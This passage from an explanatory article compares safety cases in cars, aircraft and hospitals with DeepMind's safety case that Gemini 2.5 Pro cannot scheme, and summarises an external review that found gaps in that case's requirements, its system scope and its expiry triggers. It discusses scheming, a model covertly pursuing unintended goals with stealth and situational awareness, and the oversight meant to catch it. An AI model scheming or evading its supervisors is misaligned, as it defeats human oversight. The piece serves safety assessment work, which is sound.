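| What did testers examine in the assembled system? | A report on closed-loop tests | The "integration test" replayed stored images |
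| What happens after a change? | The plan for monitoring and updates | There are no defined triggers, or nobody has the authority to suspend the system |

The third document has different names in different sectors. In a car, it is the carmaker's check of a "safety element out of context". In an aircraft, it is part of the installation approval, and in an English hospital it is part of the hospital's own safety case.

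An assessor asking the first question would doubt SMIRK's 93% accuracy target because it was borrowed. The target may be adequate, but it doesn't show whether a detector that reaches 94% is safe enough.

### The questions applied to a language model

The same questions are useful for language models. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about *scheming*, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. In the terms used for cars, the model is the component, and the staff and software that supervise it are the rest of the system.

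*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind described its evaluations in detail but did not link them to specific safety requirements or to a required level of statistical confidence, so a reader cannot tell which results would have been unacceptable. The safety case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above a billion dollars, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

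The assumptions about the surrounding system were also unclear. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other software around it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Android and Chrome.

DeepMind explicitly assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at two billion dollars or more in the UK alone. In 2012, an erroneous software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars within 45 minutes. In each case, one change that passed the ordinary checks was enough to cause the damage, without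 any stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, and neither case was deliberate sabotage, but the CrowdStrike failure alone refutes the assumption as DeepMind stated it.

On shared failures, the reviewers judged the stealth tests less independent of one another than their number suggests. They also warned that copies of a model are more likely than human employees to make the same errors at the same time. On the assembled system, they found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. The same gap arises when a component tested on stored images is used in a moving car.

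The safety case also lacked triggers for a new evaluation. It was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but it had no measurable criterion for when it would expire. This matters because the safety case relies on the model lacking planning ability and awareness of context, which developers are trying to improve to make models more useful.

The review was limited because Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and saw only what it had published, so the company may have a hazard analysis they didn't see. They also judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether it had supported one or was only a research exercise. An assessor in this position can conclude that the developers have not demonstrated safety, but not that the model is dangerous.

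The review took six people about one day a week for three months. Barrett and colleagues write that if they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analyses. Assessors of a car or a medical device can likewise save time by asking for the hazard analysis and the list of assumptions before they study any test results.
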